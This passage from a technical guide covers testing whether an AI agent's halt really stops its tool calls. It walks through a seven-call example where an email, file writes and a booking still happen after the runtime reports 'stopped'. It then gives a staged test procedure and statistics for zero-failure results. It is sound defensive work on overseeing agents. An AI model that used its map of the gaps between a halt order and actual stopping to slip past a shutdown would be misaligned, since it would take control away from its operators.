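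Each latency depends on a single call, so the table also shows what to fix. If the runtime had cleared G's retry timer, the first latency would have been zero and the firm would have no unwanted booking. If the export tool had stopped within a second of being cancelled, the last effect would have been E's email at 12 s. Shortening the 140 s requires a separate fix, a time limit on the server that runs the query.

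### Completeness at a deadline

Halt completeness is the share of calls open at the halt that have stopped by a stated deadline. D had already committed and had no work left, so six calls were open. G counts as open because its retry timer was still running at 0 s, although nothing was executing for it.

Suppose the deadline is 10 s. By then the halt had stopped A and B, and G had finished after making its booking. Three of the six calls could do nothing more, so completeness was 50%, but the halt itself had stopped only two, or 33%.

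| Deadline | Calls that have stopped | Halt completeness | Calls with a late effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A, B | 33% | F |
| 10 s | A, B, G | 50% | F, G |
| 60 s | A, B, E, G | 67% | E, F, G |
| 100 s | A, B, E, F, G | 83% | E, F, G |
| 140 s | All six | 100% | E, F, G |

Completeness eventually reaches 100% because calls finish on their own. A tester should therefore choose the deadline before seeing any results and report late effects alongside completeness. Both measures are needed because a fix can improve one without changing the other. Clearing G's timer, for example, would reduce the number of calls with late effects from three to two but leave completeness at 10 s at 50%.

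Counting calls also hides how much each one did. F wrote about 95 files after the halt, while E sent one email and G made one booking. The firm may care most about the booking, so the report should describe the late effects as well as count them.

### Why the runtime and the tool-side logs disagree

The next table compares the runtime's record with the tool-side logs, which for B means the operating system's process list and file times.

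| Call | Runtime's record at 10 s | Tool-side logs read at 10 s | Tool-side logs read at 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dropped | No entry | No entry |
| B | Exited at 2 s | Exited at 2 s | Exited at 2 s |
| C | Running | Running | Ended at 140 s |
| D | Unknown | Committed at −1 s | Committed at −1 s |
| E | Unknown | No entry | Sent at 12 s |
| F | Cancelled at 0.3 s | Still writing files | Last file at 95 s |
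| G | Booked at 5 s | Booked at 5 s | Booked at 5 s |

The runtime can't distinguish D from E, since each is a request without a reply. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* classes a timeout as an indefinite error, whether the operation has already happened, as in D, or will happen later, as in E. G's first attempt ended in a definite error, meaning the operation did not happen, so only the retry could make a booking.

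The tool-side logs at 10 s show what happened to D but not to E. The email provider won't send the message for another two seconds, so its log has no entry, but the log would also have no entry if the network had lost the request. Someone who scored the halt from these logs would find late effects from F and G and miss the email. If the provider's list of sent messages lagged by two minutes, even a search at 130 s would miss it.

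At 10 s, neither A nor E has an entry in the tool-side logs. A never left the runtime, but E did, and only the runtime's dispatch record shows the difference. Scoring a halt therefore requires both the tool-side logs and the dispatch record.

The two records also give different scores at 10 s.

| Basis of the score | Calls counted as open at the halt | Calls counted as stopped | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
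| The report of "stopped" at 2 s | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| The runtime's record, trusting F's label | 7 | A, B, F, G | 57% |
| The runtime's record, with F as unknown | 7 | A, B, G | 43% |
| Both records, with tool-side logs complete to 180 s | 6 | A, B, G | 50% |

The second row comes close to the last one only by luck. It wrongly counts the export as stopped, which raises the score, and it includes a payment that was never open, which lowers it. The third row is the best score the runtime could give on its own evidence, and the runtime should list D, E and F as unknown beside that score.

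### A test procedure

A firm can't learn much from waiting for real emergencies, so it needs to stage halts.

1. *Build tools with adjustable timing.* For each tool, the tester sets the delay before a request arrives, the time from receipt to commit, and the delay before the response. Other settings control whether the tool obeys a cancellation request, and whether it reports "cancelled" before its work has ended.
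2. *Fix the rules.* Before the first run, the tester writes down the deadline, the length of the observation window, the number of runs and what counts as a failure.
3. *Inject halts at each stage.* One run halts the agent while a call awaits approval, another while it is queued, and so on through dispatch, receipt, execution, commit and the returned response. Waiting to retry gets runs of its own.
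4. *Log both ends independently.* The runtime records dispatches and responses, and each tool records receipts, commits and the end of its work. The tools' log should be out of reach of both the agent and the runtime.
5. *Observe for the whole window.* Nobody ends a run early because the runtime has reported "stopped".
6. *Report whatever is unresolved.* A call that is still running or unknown when the window closes keeps that status in the results.

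Holding a call at a chosen stage before halting it takes far fewer runs than halting at random times. For the ten-second job described earlier, a randomly timed halt has about a 1% chance of falling in the blind window, so a tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Joshi's test server holds back a scripted reply until a named gate opens, so the timing never depends on a sleep command. With a payment tool, a tester could pause the call at a gate just before the commit, order the halt, and then open the gate.

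Li attaches each fault to a particular matching call, such as the second charge, so that every model is tested with the same fault at the same point. A tester can attach halts to calls in the same way. If a run never reaches the chosen call, the tester should leave it out of the failure rate and report how many such runs there were, as Li does for faults that never had a chance to occur.

The logs need a common clock or a measured clock error, because a two-second error would leave it unclear whether D committed before the halt.

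The window should be longer than the slowest delay the tester has configured, plus any lag before an effect shows up in the log. For the seven calls, 180 s is enough. A 60 s window would have ended with C and F still running, and the last effect would have to be recorded as "after 60 s or later". With simulated services, a tester can also let every request still in flight finish after the window closes, as Li does at the end of each episode. Effects found that way belong in a separate list, because a real operator who stopped watching at 180 s wouldn't have seen them.

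Leaving unresolved runs out of an average makes the halt look faster than it was. Suppose four halts take 3, 4, 5 and 8 seconds to end all work, and a fifth still has work running when the window closes at 180 s. The mean of the first four is 5 s, which omits the run that most needs attention. Across all five, the tester can report a median of 5 s and a longest time of "over 180 s".

Jepsen, a tool for testing distributed databases, marks each completed operation "ok", "fail" or "info". According to its documentation on cljdoc, an "ok" operation must have taken effect, a "fail" must not have, and an "info" may or may not have. These marks would also work for recording whether a tool call took effect, but a halt test must also record whether the call can still act.

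The tester should also run each scenario without a halt. In this example, A would then have written to the database and B would have carried on, but C, E, F and G would have done the same as they did with the halt. The comparison confirms that the halt changed only two calls.

Runs without a halt can also expose a faulty scoring program. To detect whether an agent had noticed the halt message, Munirathinam first searched for several words, including "recuse". The test account's name contained that word and appeared in lists of running processes, so one of 20 runs without a halt was wrongly scored as having noticed the message. Munirathinam then replaced the word list. The opposite check is to break the runtime deliberately, for instance by removing the code that clears retry timers, and confirm that the halt test fails. When Joshi checked a set of recorded tests this way, swapping the order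 of two parallel results changed 20 of the recorded rows.

A simulated clock lets a 140-second query finish in milliseconds, but it can't measure how long a real process takes to terminate. Joshi cites a fake clock that hid a real wait as one reason tests passed while the installed program was wrong. Cases with local processes should therefore also run in real time.

### What thirty clean runs can establish

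Suppose a run fails if any call is still open at 10 s or has a late effect, and 30 runs in a row pass. If each run independently fails with probability p, the probability that all 30 pass is (1 − p)³⁰. A runtime that mishandles 1% of halts would therefore pass all 30 runs 74% of the time, one that mishandles 5% would do so 21% of the time, and one that mishandles 10% would do so 4% of the time.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

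(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

The 30 runs are strong evidence against failure rates much above 10%, but weak evidence against lower rates. A firm that halted its agents 200 times a year could pass the test and still see about 19 failures in that year.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the upper limit is about 3/n. The paper states the rule for n above 30, but at 30 it gives 10%, already close to the exact figure.

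| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These limits are one-sided, as are the figures for 20 and 50 trials in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing. Munirathinam's two-sided interval for 0 of 20 runs reaches 17%, so a report should say which kind of limit it uses. The last row matches a calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which finds that it takes 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% failure rate.

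All these figures assume independent runs, and that assumption can matter a good deal. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports a re-run of coding agents' solutions in which none lost its verdict. The upper limit on the rate of lost verdicts was 4.95% if the solutions were independent, but 11.29% if only the 25 tasks they came from were independent.

Halt tests can easily go wrong in the same way. The calls in one halt share a runtime, so a single fault in its stop code could affect all of them. A tester who ran 30 halts with seven calls each and treated the 210 calls as independent would claim an upper limit of 1.4%, which is too low. Repeating a fully deterministic simulation 30 times is even worse, because every repeat gives the same result and the tester has only one run's worth of evidence.

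Li allows for correlation by reducing the number of runs, n, to an effective number, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here m is the average number of runs per group, and ρ measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If the 30 runs are six scenarios repeated five times, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 26%. The tester can't estimate ρ from runs with no failures, so they have to take it from other tests or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that case the 30 runs count as only six, and the limit is 39%. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually a better use of time than repeating old ones.

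The failure rate also depends on when the tester halts the call. Suppose a tool always fails if halted during the 50 ms its request spends in transit, and never fails if halted during the ten seconds it spends executing. Splitting the halts equally between the two stages would give a 50% failure rate. Halts at random moments would fail about 0.5% of the time, because calls spend so little time in transit. An equal split is good for finding faults, but the results should be listed by stage, and any overall rate should weight the stages by how often halts occur in each during real use.

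A bare "0%" omits most of this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a denominator or a rounding rule, it doesn't even establish that there were no failures. One failure in 300 runs also rounds to 0%. Denominators in published AI evaluations differ in kind too. One result from OpenAI was based on repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection was and how long the patients were observed. For a halt, those questions apply to the tool-side logs and the observation window.

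### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the seven-call halt, treated as a single staged run.

| Item | Entry for this halt |
|---|---|
| Deadline and observation window, fixed beforehand | 10 s and 180 s after acceptance |
| Stage of each call at the halt | A queued; B, C and F executing; D committed; E dispatched; G waiting to retry |
| Calls open at the halt | 6, plus D, which had committed but had no response |
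| State at the deadline | 2 stopped by the halt, 1 finished with a late effect, 3 not stopped |
| Halt completeness at the deadline | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Late effects during the window | E: one email at 12 s; F: about 95 files until 95 s; G: one booking at 5 s |
| Last new dispatch, last effect, end of all work | 4 s, 95 s, 140 s |
| Runtime's own report | "Stopped" at 2 s, with five of the seven calls' outcomes still to check |
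| Unresolved when the window closed | None |
| Evidence | Runtime's dispatch record and tool-side logs; largest clock error and log delay |
| Runs and failures | 1 run, 1 failure; for a series, also the number of distinct scenarios, the results by stage and the 95% upper limit |
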